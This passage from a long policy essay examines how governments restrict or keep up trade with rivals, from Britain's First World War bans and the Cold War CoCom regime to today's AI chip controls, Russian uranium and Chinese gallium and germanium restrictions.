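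The committee found that Britain and Germany depended on each other. About 44 percent of Britain's imports from Germany were goods for which Germany was the main supplier, including sugar and coal-tar dyes, and Germany needed wool from Britain and the British colonies. The Admiralty wanted to deny Germany food and raw materials. The committee recommended a narrower ban on cotton, wool, rubber, jute and coal, but the cabinet rejected even that because it expected the war to end before shortages could have much effect.

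Britain therefore began the war by banning only about 20 percent of the goods it would eventually keep from the enemy. At the end of August 1915, about half were still legal. On average, Britain took nine months to ban finished goods, a year for intermediate goods and a year and a half for raw materials. Substitute goods, such as second-hand uniforms that the enemy could take apart for their cloth, took about two years. Britain banned military saddles from the start, but merchants could sell Germany harness-making machines until December 1917.

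The government also added products faster when it expected a long war. In two later periods when ministers hoped for a quick victory, they added an average of 6 and 12 products a month, compared with between 17 and 30 in the three periods when they expected a long war.

This is good evidence that Britain adjusted its policy to the war, but weaker evidence that conversion time was the reason. Nobody could measure conversion times directly, so Grinberg infers them from each product's place in the supply chain. A government that started with obvious military goods and then closed loopholes would have banned products in a similar order.

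Britain allowed machine gun exports until February 1915 because most officers thought the guns useful only in static warfare. The policy changed because the guns' expected usefulness changed. A rule of banning weapons first can't explain the delay, and neither can a change in conversion time, since a machine gun reached the front just as quickly in 1914.

The revenue half of the theory has less support because the data do not show what each product was worth to the state. The evidence for it comes mainly from import licences and the committee's debates.

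### Wheat, coal, dyes and hosiery needles

In the Crimean War of 1854 to 1856, Britain allowed trade with the enemy in wheat while Russia banned it. According to the theory, they differed because Britain was preparing for a short campaign far from home and Russia for a long one on its own soil. Britain again expected a short war in the First World War, but it banned wheat trade with the enemy within about a month of entering, because wheat quickly becomes soldiers' bread and Britain wanted to secure its own army's rations.

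Coal is harder to explain with Grinberg's theory. Britain allowed coal to reach the enemy for the first year of the First World War, when warships ran on it, but banned it in the Second World War, when most navies had switched to oil. Under the theory, the policy changed because British leaders expected a long fight for survival in 1939. But warships can burn coal immediately, so its conversion time is short enough to matter even in a short war, and Grinberg argues elsewhere that coal exporters can easily find other customers. Her rule therefore points to a ban in 1914, unless Germany already had so much coal that British supplies made little difference.

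Dyes and hosiery needles fit the revenue argument well. British textile firms depended on German dyes, so the government licensed imports despite a general ban on direct trade. It revoked those licences after March 1915, as the war became longer and more threatening. After August 1916 it allowed in only German hosiery needles and the occasional German publication. It licensed imports of German dyes again in the Second World War.

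Germany loosened its own controls in 1917. According to *Trade in War*, its leaders believed submarine warfare would win the war within six months, so they thought it was safe to sell dyes to enemy countries at very high prices. A review published by the IMF (2025) says instead that Germany allowed more trade once a long war became clear, which would contradict the book's theory. The book's account rests on a full case study and is more convincing on timing, but Germany also badly needed foreign currency, so the sales aren't clear evidence for either explanation.

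### British rubber for German binoculars

Before the war Britain got about 60 percent of its optical glass from Jena in Germany, 30 percent from Paris and the remaining 10 percent from one British firm, Chance Brothers, according to Optics and Photonics News' *The British Glass Scramble*. Armies needed the glass for binoculars, gunsights and rangefinders, but like rare earth magnets, it cost very little relative to its importance. An MP told the House of Commons that Britain imported about 14 tons from Germany in 1913, worth £6,000 (Hansard, 1915).

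Germany lacked natural rubber because of the Allied blockade, and its synthetic rubber was poor. By early 1915 its army was considering steel tyres for supply trucks. Later that year British and German representatives used Swiss intermediaries to negotiate a swap of rubber for optical instruments.

The talks began with 8,000 to 10,000 pairs each of infantry officers' and artillery officers' binoculars. Germany then offered 10,000 to 15,000 of each within six weeks. It also offered at least 10,000 simpler pairs immediately and another 5,000 a month, along with 5,000 to 10,000 gunsights a month and as many rangefinders as Britain wanted. Britain would ship rubber from Africa and South-East Asia to Switzerland. Optics and Photonics News reports instead that Germany promised 30,000 binoculars by the end of the year and 15,000 a month after that.

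Historians disagree about whether the swap took place. Adam Hochschild writes that Germany delivered about 32,000 pairs in August 1915, while Guy Hartcup and Alan Simmonds put deliveries at about 30,000 by the end of the year. John Heilbron and Optics and Photonics News conclude that neither side carried out the agreement.

It seems somewhat more likely that the deal was never carried out. The number supposedly delivered is close to the 30,000 pairs Germany promised, so later writers may have mistaken the promise for a shipment. Hochschild also found no record of the rubber or of any later deliveries. But Hartcup worked from British archives, so a first shipment remains possible.

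Even as a plan, the swap fits Grinberg's theory poorly. Under the theory, each government should have refused to sell, because both goods were useful at the front almost immediately and neither earned the seller much. Britain had in fact banned exports of raw rubber in September 1914. But the theory considers each product separately, while the negotiators treated the two as a package. Each side was willing to help the enemy in exchange for something it needed more. Bargaining theory explains this better, and it suggests that governments may trade goods of direct military value if each side has a serious enough shortage.

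### How Britain replaced German glass

Britain solved its shortage mainly by making more glass. In June 1915 the government offered Chance Brothers money for new plant, scientific help and ten years of exclusive military contracts. By November 1916 the firm could produce about 70,000 pounds of optical glass a year, more than twice what Britain had imported from Germany in 1913. Britain never became fully self-sufficient, but by 1918 Chance Brothers could make almost every type of glass that Jena had sold before the war.

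Substitution therefore took less than two years for most of what Britain needed, although some of that work began before the government's offer. Optics and Photonics News describes Chance Brothers as reluctant to expand, but the MP quoted in Hansard said in May 1915 that the company had already opened new works without state money and would soon produce eight to ten times its pre-war output.

Poor organisation also made the initial shortage worse. *The Optical Munitions Industry in Great Britain, 1888–1923* (2014), by the historian Stephen Sambrook, finds that for ten months the War Office misjudged how many instruments it needed and often failed to order from the firms best able to make them. Better planning might have reduced British dependence on German glass before any new factory opened.

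Reliance on imported food was also a poor guide to which country would go short in the First World War. Britain produced only 35 percent of its food at the start of the war and Germany produced 80 percent, but Britain fed its people adequately while Germany suffered shortages. Broadberry and Vonyó, in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the Allied blockade. They blame the rest largely on a collapse in farm output after Germany mobilised too many people and resources for the war.

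Business at the British glassmaker Chance Brothers slumped in 1919 when military demand disappeared. An MP had warned that German firms would undercut British glass after the war and proposed that military contracts require British-made parts. Companies building new sources of gallium or rare earths today face the same risk.

### Russian gas through Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but Russian gas kept flowing through Ukrainian pipelines to European buyers for almost three more years. The flow ended on 1 January 2025, when a five-year transit contract expired and Ukraine refused to renew it. *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* (Grinberg 2026) reports that Russian oil was still crossing Ukraine in early 2026.

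Ukraine banned direct imports from Russia in April 2022 and direct exports in September. The delay fits the theory reasonably well, because many people first expected Russia to win within days and only later saw that the war would be long. Ukraine's continued transit of Russian gas fits less well, because by the end of 2022 the country was fighting a long war for its survival, which is when governments should be most willing to give up revenue. But Ukraine also depended on European support, and some of its neighbours wanted the gas, so it could have lost more than the transit fees by ending the transit early.

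American sanctions on Russia followed an order similar to that of Britain's bans. By May 2022 Washington was targeting goods related to Russian defence production, such as engines and radio transmitters. It later added intermediate goods and, after about 15 months, raw materials. The United States still imported Russian palladium, and several European countries still bought Russian nuclear fuel.

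Two other wars are harder for the theory to explain. Britain and Argentina cut off trade immediately in the Falklands War of 1982, as India and Pakistan did in the Kargil War of 1999. Both wars lasted only a few months and threatened neither side's survival, so under the theory much of the trade should have continued. Grinberg mentions both as part of the variation she wants to explain, but neither is among the five cases she studies in detail: the Crimean War, Britain and Germany in the First World War, Britain in the Second World War, and American conflicts since the Cold War.

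### How quickly AI chips become military strength

An AI chip's conversion time depends on how the buyer uses it. The times in this table count from when the seller ships the goods, and they are rough assumptions, not measurements.

| Good and use | What has to happen | Assumed conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips that run an existing model for an army or intelligence agency | Delivery and installation in an existing data centre | 1–3 months |
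| AI chips that train a new model for military use | Installation, training, testing and adaptation to military systems | 1–2 years |
| AI chips that make civilian companies more productive | Commercial use, economic growth, taxation and arms purchases | Several years |
| Advanced chipmaking machines | Building and perfecting a production line, then using its chips | 5 years or more |

In a war expected to last three months, only the use in the first row could help the enemy in time. Even for that use, an extra shipment might add little, because the enemy's army could take over chips that its country's companies already own. Those chips would act like the gunpowder stockpile. Grinberg's theory therefore gives a government little reason to stop chip sales if it expects only a short war. In a rivalry expected to last ten years, every use in the table matters.

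Faster AI progress makes chips more dangerous to sell. It could shorten the time in the second row, for instance if AI did much of the work of adapting new models to military systems. It would also raise the stakes, so a government should be willing to give up more revenue. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to other customers, losing Chinese buyers costs the United States little.

How fast officials expect AI to progress also affects which controls matter most. If they believe the next three years will decide who leads in AI, chips sold today are dangerous, while chipmaking machines that need five years to produce results are much less so. If they expect slow progress over several decades, the machines matter more, because they could give China its own supply of chips long after today's chips are obsolete.

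In January 2026 the United States eased its licensing policy for some AI chips while limits on the most advanced chipmaking machines stayed in place. Britain did the opposite in 1914, when it banned finished military goods and allowed machinery. The American policy makes sense if officials expect a long rivalry. It also makes sense if they want to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, since selling them the machines would help end that dependence.

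The theory also assumes that neutral countries will replace much of the trade a government bans. The Declaration of Paris of 1856 protected neutral shipping, so a country that stopped selling to its enemy often lost the business to others. This assumption holds only partly for AI chips. The United States can deny China more than Britain could deny Germany in 1914, because Nvidia has no equal rival and the foreign direct product rule binds factories abroad.

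Buyers can evade export controls through resale. Grinberg notes that China has obtained advanced American chips through third countries, and that American circuits reached Russia through Turkey despite sanctions. In *Trade in War* she compares today's chip controls with those of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. She expects that without a similar body covering all the major suppliers, American controls will raise China's costs but not keep the technology out. Her argument is more convincing for chips, which smugglers can hide among ordinary cargo, than for huge machines that need regular support from their manufacturer.

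The greatest difficulty with the wartime comparison is that the United States and China are not at war. A wartime government can compare a product's conversion time with the expected end of the fighting, but a peacetime rivalry has no obvious end. Grinberg therefore warns against applying her theory directly to peacetime, when a control must last indefinitely because the target can catch up once the control ends. Companies also have more influence in peacetime. In 1914, British lead exporters persuaded the government to narrow a ban but not to drop it, whereas chip companies today can lobby against the controls themselves.

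Conversion time is also a poor guide to a good's value as a threat. Magnets may take many months to become weapons, but a lack of them can stop a factory within weeks. China could therefore win concessions with a cutoff that had almost no effect on the battlefield. Grinberg argues that a short Chinese cutoff of rare earths would not significantly affect American production, because buyers could use stockpiles and intermediaries, but Ford's temporary plant closure in 2025 suggests that it would, at least for carmakers.

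### Whether interdependence prevents war

Many scholars argue that countries with close economic ties are less likely to fight because war would end their trade. Grinberg disputes this, arguing that leaders can choose to keep trading during a war. The more two economies need each other's goods, the more reason they have to keep trading if they fight, so the threat of losing that trade may deter them less.

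Grinberg expects any war between the United States and China to be short and limited, because both have nuclear weapons. In such a war, she thinks the two countries would probably keep trading goods such as Chinese aluminium plate and American wood pulp, and possibly the graphite that American carmakers need for batteries.

Dale Copeland, who defends a version of the older view, emphasizes the trade that leaders expect in the future. A country that expects decades of profitable trade has a reason to keep the peace, even if some of that trade would survive a war. A country that expects its rival to cut off trade has less to lose by fighting. Japan imported more than 80 percent of its oil from the United States before the American embargo of 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor within months of the embargo. On this view, a control that looks permanent could be more dangerous than a brief cutoff.

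Defenders of the older view can also point out that legal trade may still become very expensive. Grinberg studies what governments permit, not how much trade takes place. She acknowledges that recorded trade between enemies usually falls sharply, although some continues through neutral countries and doesn't appear in the statistics. Longer routes, scarce insurance and damaged ports could make a war costly even if neither government banned any trade.

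The two positions are closer than they first appear. Grinberg accepts that trade might deter long wars for survival more than short, limited ones, because governments would cut off more trade in a long war. But leaders act on the kind of war they expect, and in 1914 European governments expected the war to end by Christmas, so the cost of losing trade for four years probably did little to restrain them.

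## Trade between hostile powers in peacetime

Six well-known disputes between 1939 and 2026 show how rivals at peace bargain over critical goods. The history of CoCom, which operated through most of the Cold War, also shows this.

### German machinery for Soviet oil and grain

In August 1939 German planners expected a British blockade. They calculated that if the Soviet Union also refused to trade, Germany would fall short of its wartime needs by 9.9 million tons of oil and 260,000 tons of manganese, which is essential for making steel. Germany had only three to six months of oil in stock. The Soviet Union wanted machine tools, warships and weapon designs but was in less of a hurry. It was also negotiating with Britain and France, and the previous winter Stalin had turned down Hitler's low first offer.

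Germany and the Soviet Union signed a credit agreement dated 19 August 1939, four days before their non-aggression pact. Germany lent 200 million Reichsmarks for Soviet purchases of German equipment, and the Soviet Union promised to repay the loan in raw materials from 1946. A larger agreement in February 1940 gave the Soviet Union 18 months to deliver its goods and Germany 27, because German machines took longer to supply than Soviet grain. To keep Germany from taking the grain without delivering the machines, the negotiators agreed to compare deliveries at regular intervals. Either side could suspend its shipments if the other fell too far behind.

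Both sides used delay as leverage. In early 1940 the Soviet Union stopped shipping oil and grain while German deliveries lagged. On 30 March Hitler gave Soviet orders priority even over those of the German armed forces, and Soviet shipments resumed in April. The German ambassador in Moscow thought they resumed less because of Hitler's decision than because the invasion of Norway had removed the danger of a British landing in Scandinavia.

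In August 1940 Hermann Göring told the army's chief economic planner that Hitler wanted punctual deliveries to the Soviet Union only until the following spring. German shipments then fell behind schedule, while the Soviet Union, anxious not to provoke an attack, delivered on time until Germany invaded in June 1941. From February 1940 Germany received about 1.6 million tons of grain, 900,000 tons of oil and 140,000 tons of manganese from the Soviet Union, which helped it carry out the invasion.

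The arrangement lasted 22 months. The right to suspend deliveries gave each side some protection while both governments wanted the next shipment, but it was useless once Germany planned to seize what it had been buying. Germany could also use its imports sooner, because Soviet oil could fuel its tanks within weeks, while most of the German machinery needed years to strengthen the Red Army. The Soviet Union did use an unfinished German cruiser, whose few working guns shelled German troops outside Leningrad in September 1941.

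### The oil embargo on Japan

The United States gradually restricted trade with Japan during Japan's war in China. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would leave the two countries' commercial treaty. A year later it restricted exports of aircraft parts, machine tools and aviation fuel, and in autumn 1940 it added scrap iron and steel. Officials kept allowing exports of ordinary oil because they feared that a cutoff would provoke Japan. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets that month and announced an oil ban on 1 August.

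Britain joined the embargo, as did the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the oilfields of the East Indies, so Japan had nowhere else to buy enough oil. The United States needed little from Japan, since its main import from there was silk. Drezner's theory predicts a moderate concession when the gap in costs between rivals is this wide, and Japan offered one in November, when it proposed to leave southern Indochina in exchange for oil. The United States wanted Japanese troops out of all of Indochina and China, and the talks failed. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, four months after the ban.

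Japan's oil stockpile made the dispute more dangerous, whereas in Kranz's model a stockpile protects a country. Japan had less than two years' supply, which shrank with every week of talks, and its naval leaders argued that they had to fight while they still had fuel. Japan could also hope to replace American oil by conquering the East Indies. Seizing Taiwan would be a much less reliable way for China to get advanced chips, because a captured chip plant would still need foreign machines, materials and technical support.

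The embargo may have been harsher than President Roosevelt intended. After the freeze, Japan needed a licence to pay for any oil. Some historians argue that Roosevelt expected officials to approve limited sales, which they never did. Others think he knew they were approving none and accepted it. The embargo was only one cause of the war between Japan and the United States, which were already in conflict over the war in China and Japan's alliance with Germany.

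### Soviet manganese and chrome after 1948

From 1 March 1948, every American shipment to the Soviet Union and its satellites needed a separate licence, according to the *Memorandum Prepared in the Department of Commerce*. The United States tightened these controls over the next few years. The Press (1952) reported that American exports to communist countries fell from more than $173 million a quarter in 1947 to less than $150,000 in the last quarter of 1951.

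The Soviet Union could retaliate by restricting manganese exports, because the United States imported about 90 percent of the manganese it used. The CIA's *Manganese in the Soviet Bloc* (1955) puts the Soviet share of American import needs in 1948 at 25 percent. *Manganese* (1952), by Norwood Melcher of the US Bureau of Mines, gives 34 percent of imports. Soviet shipments fell from 387,000 tons in 1948 to 74,000 in 1949 and 59,000 in 1950, and soon to almost nothing.

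The Greymouth Evening Star's *America Permits Export of Oil Plant to Soviet* (1949) describes an unofficial Soviet embargo on manganese and chrome ore in retaliation for the American controls. Moscow did not announce the embargo or set public terms for ending it. A shortage at home is a less likely reason for the embargo, since Soviet manganese output had passed its pre-war peak by 1950. The newspaper also reports that the United States had just approved the export of $500,000 of oilfield machinery, while traders said that 40,000 tons of Soviet ore were on their way to American ports. These shipments may have been a small swap, which did not lead to a larger one.

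American buyers replaced the Soviet ore quickly. Melcher reports that total manganese imports rose by about 290,000 short tons in 1949 and by about the same amount in 1950, as India, South Africa and the Gold Coast (now Ghana) shipped more. The Soviet share fell from about 15 percent in the first four months of 1949 to 1 percent a year later, according to a newspaper item headed *American Industry Solves Problem*. But prices rose, and a shortage of railway wagons limited shipments of South African ore. Steelmakers also had to use a lower-grade manganese alloy, which raised production costs but did not make the steel worse.

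American diplomats expected further Soviet cutoffs. In February 1951, John McCloy, the US High Commissioner for Germany, told a meeting of ambassadors that Moscow was probably leading the move to end East-West trade. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the ambassadors recommended speeding up the search for other suppliers and markets for Western Europe.

The CIA judged that the manganese cutoff had only a temporary effect and apparently hurt the Soviet economy. By the end of 1952 the Soviet Union was again offering ore in the West. In January 1954 Moscow offered the United States 600,000 tons, more than one and a half times its 1948 shipments, in exchange for 20,000 tons of butter. No trade had followed by the time the CIA completed its report.

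The Soviet Union failed partly because a quarter or a third of the market was too small a share to give it a chokepoint. Under the substitution formula discussed earlier, with the same illustrative elasticity of 5, losing suppliers with 34 percent of spending raises the cost of an input by about 11 percent, while losing suppliers with 90 percent, China's share of rare earth refining, raises it by 78 percent. America's quick success with manganese is therefore weak evidence that it could replace Chinese rare earths as easily.

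The new manganese suppliers faced the same risk as British glassmakers after the First World War. When Soviet ore returned to the market, producers in India and the Philippines reported competition from it. Western buyers also returned to Soviet chrome. The United States had stockpiled more than three years' supply by 1960, yet by about 1980 the Soviet Union was meeting roughly a fifth of NATO countries' needs.

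### The grain embargo of 1980 to 1981

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter announced in January 1980 that the United States would withhold 17 million tons of grain, most of it for animal feed. He wanted Soviet troops to leave Afghanistan. The Soviet harvest had been poor, and American farmers had been supplying most Soviet grain imports. Carter still allowed the 8 million tons a year that a 1975 agreement guaranteed.

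Canada, Australia and the European Community promised not to replace the American grain, but Argentina refused. It sold grain to the Soviet Union at a higher price, while some of its usual customers bought American grain instead. In the year to June 1980 the Soviet Union imported roughly 31 million tons, compared with the about 37 million American officials had expected without an embargo. The embargo therefore reduced Soviet imports by only about a third of the amount Carter had withheld.

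President Ronald Reagan, who had promised farmers he would end the embargo, lifted it in April 1981. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. The United States had supplied around 70 percent of Soviet grain imports before the embargo, but its share stayed below half for several years afterwards.

The embargo also led customers to see the United States as a less reliable supplier. Congress responded with a law that protected existing farm export contracts from most new embargoes for 270 days. The law partly addressed the commitment problem, but it also weakened any future threat to cut off grain.

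### The Siberian gas pipeline

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. His main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Soviet Union needed turbines to pump the gas. Western European governments wanted the gas and, during a recession, the orders for their factories.

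European companies could still build the turbines using American designs and parts. In June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts. The foreign direct product rule now rests on a similar claim of authority over foreign companies that use American technology.

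The allies refused to comply. France ordered the local subsidiary of the American company Dresser Industries to deliver its equipment, and Britain forbade several companies to obey the American ban. West German and Italian companies shipped their equipment too. The United States blacklisted some of the companies, but its position was weak because Reagan had just extended the grain agreement with Moscow for a year. He lifted the sanctions in November 1982, when the allies agreed to study tighter controls on strategic technology and credit. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by early 1984.

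The wider ban lasted less than five months. European governments had enough reason to resist it without any threat from Moscow. The United States also lacked a true chokepoint, since a French company had a licence to make the most important turbine part and Soviet factories were developing their own turbines. Advanced chipmakers today would find such an order much harder to defy, and they have more to lose from an American blacklist.

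### Why CoCom lasted from 1949 to 1994

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools, that members agreed not to sell freely to the Soviet bloc. CoCom rested on an informal agreement rather than a treaty, and its decisions had to be unanimous, so one member could block another's sale.

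One explanation for its long life is that the Soviet bloc controlled few chokepoints and so could do little to punish the members. Most of what the bloc sold was fuel, timber, grain or metals that the West could also buy elsewhere. The manganese episode supports this explanation, because Moscow's largest attempt at mineral retaliation failed within two years.

But the Soviet Union had some leverage. Around 1980 it supplied much of the titanium that NATO countries used and about a fifth of their chromium and platinum. A sudden titanium cutoff could have hurt aircraft makers for a time. Moscow mostly kept selling, partly because it needed foreign currency to buy grain and machinery. That need may have protected CoCom from retaliation as much as the Soviet Union's lack of chokepoints did.

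The lack of chokepoints also does not explain why the controls changed so much. Members shortened their lists in the 1950s, and Britain dropped its extra restrictions on China in 1957. European and Japanese companies pushed for more trade in the 1960s and 1970s, and governments tightened enforcement in the 1980s. The bloc's ability to retaliate did not rise and fall with these changes. The timing better fits changes in how dangerous the Soviet Union seemed and in how much money members could make by trading with it.

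The United States could also pressure its allies to comply. Under the Battle Act of 1951 it threatened to stop aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc, and it was protecting many of those countries from Soviet attack. CoCom made compliance easier by allowing exceptions. In 1952 and 1953, countries that received American aid shipped about $15 million of embargoed goods to the bloc, while total Western exports to it were about $2.7 billion.

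CoCom outlasted many of its individual controls, but its survival did not mean that they worked well. In the 1980s it had a staff of only 14 and no power to punish violators. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union eight machines for milling propellers, which American officials said made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. A 1982 CIA report estimated that Soviet intelligence services obtained about 70 percent of the militarily useful Western technology the country acquired.

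CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and they wanted to bring Russia into the world economy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gives members no veto over each other's exports. The Soviet bloc's lack of chokepoints probably kept members' losses from the controls low enough for CoCom to survive, but CoCom also needed a common enemy and American pressure. Conditions are less favourable for compute controls, since China can retaliate with rare earths and is a far bigger customer for allied companies than the Soviet Union was.

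### Russian enriched uranium after 2022

American purchases of Russian nuclear fuel show what can happen when the target of a control has a chokepoint of its own. Most reactors need uranium that has been enriched to contain more of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Russia has about 44 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, according to Reuters' *Russia restricts enriched uranium exports to the United States*.

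American dependence on Russian enriched uranium grew partly out of disarmament. From 1993 to 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. The last American-owned commercial enrichment plant of that period closed in 2013. According to the EIA's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), Russia still provided 26 percent of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025, while plants in the United States provided 23 percent.

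The amount of money involved is small. nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026) puts the 2025 purchases at 3.28 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. At the average price American operators paid, that comes to about $360 million. Nuclear reactors generate about a fifth of American electricity, so Russian enrichment supports roughly 5 percent of the country's supply.

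In May 2024 President Joe Biden signed a law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium until 2040. United24 Media's *Russia Leads US Nuclear Fuel Imports in 2024 Defying Enriched Uranium Ban* (2025) explains that the Energy Department can grant waivers until 2028 if buyers have no alternative or the imports are in the national interest. The law is meant to end American dependence on Russian uranium and does not require any concession from Russia. The waivers give American companies time to find or build other supplies.

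Russia responded in November 2024 with its own restriction on uranium exports to the United States. World Nuclear News' *Russia places 'tit-for-tat' ban on US uranium exports* (2024) reports that the restriction also allowed exceptions, through one-off licences from Russia's export control agency. In October 2025 Russia extended the restriction to 31 December 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *Russia* (2024), so it is due to expire when the American waivers run out.

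Both governments now ban the trade by law but still permit it in practice. Russia's share of American enrichment purchases fell from nearly 27 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024, but rose to 26 percent in 2025, the first full year with both restrictions in force. A decade earlier it had been 17 percent. In November 2026 the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said the terms of supply to the United States had not changed, according to Interfax's *Лихачев сообщил о сохранении прежних параметров поставок урана в США* (2026).

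Neither side has much reason to stop the trade immediately. The American fuel company Centrus Energy (2025) announced that it has waivers for the deliveries it has committed to buy in 2026 and 2027. The company's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) adds that its Russian contract requires it to pay for a minimum amount each year even if it orders less. For Russia, a cutoff would mean losing customers sooner. *Russia continues to export uranium to United States* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, argues that Moscow also uses the trade to interest Washington in closer economic ties, hoping to soften American policy.

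The harder test comes in 2028, because Centrus expects its expanded Ohio plant to add capacity in 2029 (EconoTimes, *Centrus Begins Shipping Equipment for Ohio Uranium Expansion*, 2026), a year after the last waivers can apply. At the end of 2025, American reactor owners held nearly three times as much uranium as they had loaded into reactors that year. Some of it still has to be enriched, so the total overstates how long they could do without Russia. OSW thought in June 2025 that a complete end to Russian deliveries was becoming less likely. If the new plants are late, Congress may have to choose between extending the waivers and accepting a shortage.

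### Comparing the cases

The table puts the six disputes beside CoCom.

| Case | What each side needed | Other sources | Main demand | What followed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1939–1941 | Germany: oil, grain and metals. Soviet Union: machinery and weapons | Few for Germany; more for the Soviet Union | Prompt delivery | Both used delays, then Germany invaded | 22 months |
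| US oil embargo on Japan, 1941 | Japan: oil. US: little | None large enough, except by conquest | Leave China and Indochina | Japan offered a partial withdrawal, then attacked | 4 months |
| Soviet manganese and chrome, from 1948 | US: both ores. Soviet Union: industrial equipment | India, South Africa, Gold Coast and Brazil for manganese | None announced | US controls grew tighter and buyers switched | About 4 years, until Soviet offers resumed |
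| US grain embargo, 1980–1981 | Soviet Union: feed grain. US: farm sales | Argentina and others | Leave Afghanistan | No withdrawal; US lost market share | 15 months |
| Siberian pipeline sanctions, 1981–1982 | Soviet Union: turbines. Western Europe: gas and orders | European and Soviet manufacturers | End martial law in Poland | Allies defied the US | 11 months |
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Soviet bloc: technology. West: some metals, later gas | Smuggling and Soviet industry for the bloc; other mines for the West | No single demand | Members changed the lists repeatedly | 44 years |
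| Russian enriched uranium, from 2024 | US: enrichment. Russia: revenue and customers | Too few until new plants open | No concession; the US wants to end its dependence | Both sides banned the trade but licensed it | Still in force in late 2026 |

The three American measures tied to a specific political demand secured nothing that Washington asked for while they were in force, and each lasted less than a year and a half. CoCom lasted far longer, perhaps because its members mainly wanted to slow the Soviet bloc's military progress. A government can keep such a control for decades without having to admit that it has failed, but an unmet political demand is easy to see, as it was when Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan. Compute controls resemble CoCom in this respect, although they become more like the grain embargo if Washington starts offering to ease them in exchange for something else.

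Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. They are also famous, and disputes often become famous because something went wrong. A threat that worked before anyone carried it out may have left little public record, so the table probably understates how often pressure succeeds. Adding another well-known dispute, such as China's with Japan over rare earths in 2010, would not remove this bias.

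Today's supply chains also have many more layers. Manganese and grain were bulk goods that many countries produced, so a buyer mostly needed to find another seller and enough ships. A chipmaker that loses one supplier may need to redesign its product, test new materials and get permission from several governments. American and Soviet companies traded little during most of the Cold War, whereas Nvidia and American carmakers have built much of their business around Chinese customers or suppliers. None of the seven cases shows how long a control lasts when companies on both sides depend on each other this heavily.

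## Gallium and germanium, 2023 to 2026

China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, so these two metals provide a longer record of its recent mineral controls than rare earths do.

### What the two metals do

Manufacturers mostly use gallium in compounds. Electrons move about six times as fast in gallium arsenide as in silicon, which makes gallium arsenide suitable for the amplifiers that handle radio signals in phones and satellites. Gallium nitride withstands higher voltages and temperatures than silicon, so engineers use it in radar and in power electronics for data centres. AI processors are silicon chips. S&P Global's *Gallium Market Report* (2026) estimates that semiconductors take about 61 percent of the world's gallium and magnets 36 percent.

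Some of the uses in which gallium is hardest to replace are military. Gallium nitride has let manufacturers build smaller radar modules that track targets farther away and in more detail, according to *Beyond Rare Earths*, a 2025 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary, Schnebele (2026) finds that the metal has no effective substitute in many defence systems, although silicon competes with gallium arsenide in solar cells and some phones.

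Germanium lets infrared light through, so manufacturers use it to make lenses for thermal cameras and night-vision equipment. A small amount in the core of an optical fibre helps the fibre carry data with little loss. Satellite makers also use solar cells built on germanium wafers.

### How China came to make nearly all the gallium

Bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts of gallium per million. The world's bauxite holds more than a million tonnes of gallium, over a thousand times what producers made in 2025. When a refinery dissolves bauxite to make alumina, some of the gallium dissolves too, and the refinery can extract it with a resin that binds gallium. But the refinery makes its money from alumina, so it has little reason to buy the equipment to extract gallium unless the metal sells for a good price.

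Chinese authorities encouraged state-owned aluminium companies to install this equipment anyway. Their output flooded the market around 2010, and the sharp price swings that followed drove out the producers in Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany between 2013 and 2016. Chinese companies also developed a cheaper, longer-lasting resin, and one of them, Sunresin, produces up to 90 percent of the world's supply. In January 2025 MOFCOM added gallium extraction technology to its controls. Industry sources told CSIS that exports of the resin had since stopped.

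China has less control over germanium, which refiners recover from zinc residues and coal ash. Estimates of China's share range from about 60 percent of production in 2022, in a US International Trade Commission (USITC) briefing, to 91 percent of primary metal in 2025, in S&P Global's *Germanium Market Report* (2026). Belgium and Canada also produce germanium.

### Licences, a ban and a partial suspension

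China announced its first licensing rules for gallium and germanium exports in July 2023, after the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry said the rules did not target any country, and it initially approved most applications. In late 2024 the US National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, still seemed unconcerned and said there were other sources of gallium.

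In December 2024 the United States widened its chip controls and added 140 Chinese semiconductor companies to the Entity List. China responded a day later with Announcement No. 46, which banned exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. Under the announcement, China would also in principle refuse all exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, superhard materials and antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition. China also threatened companies in other countries that passed Chinese material on to American buyers.

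After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a wider truce in October 2025, China suspended the second clause for a year. The White House said in a fact sheet that China would also issue general licences for gallium, germanium and antimony, which it called "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China's notice did not mention the 2023 licensing rules.

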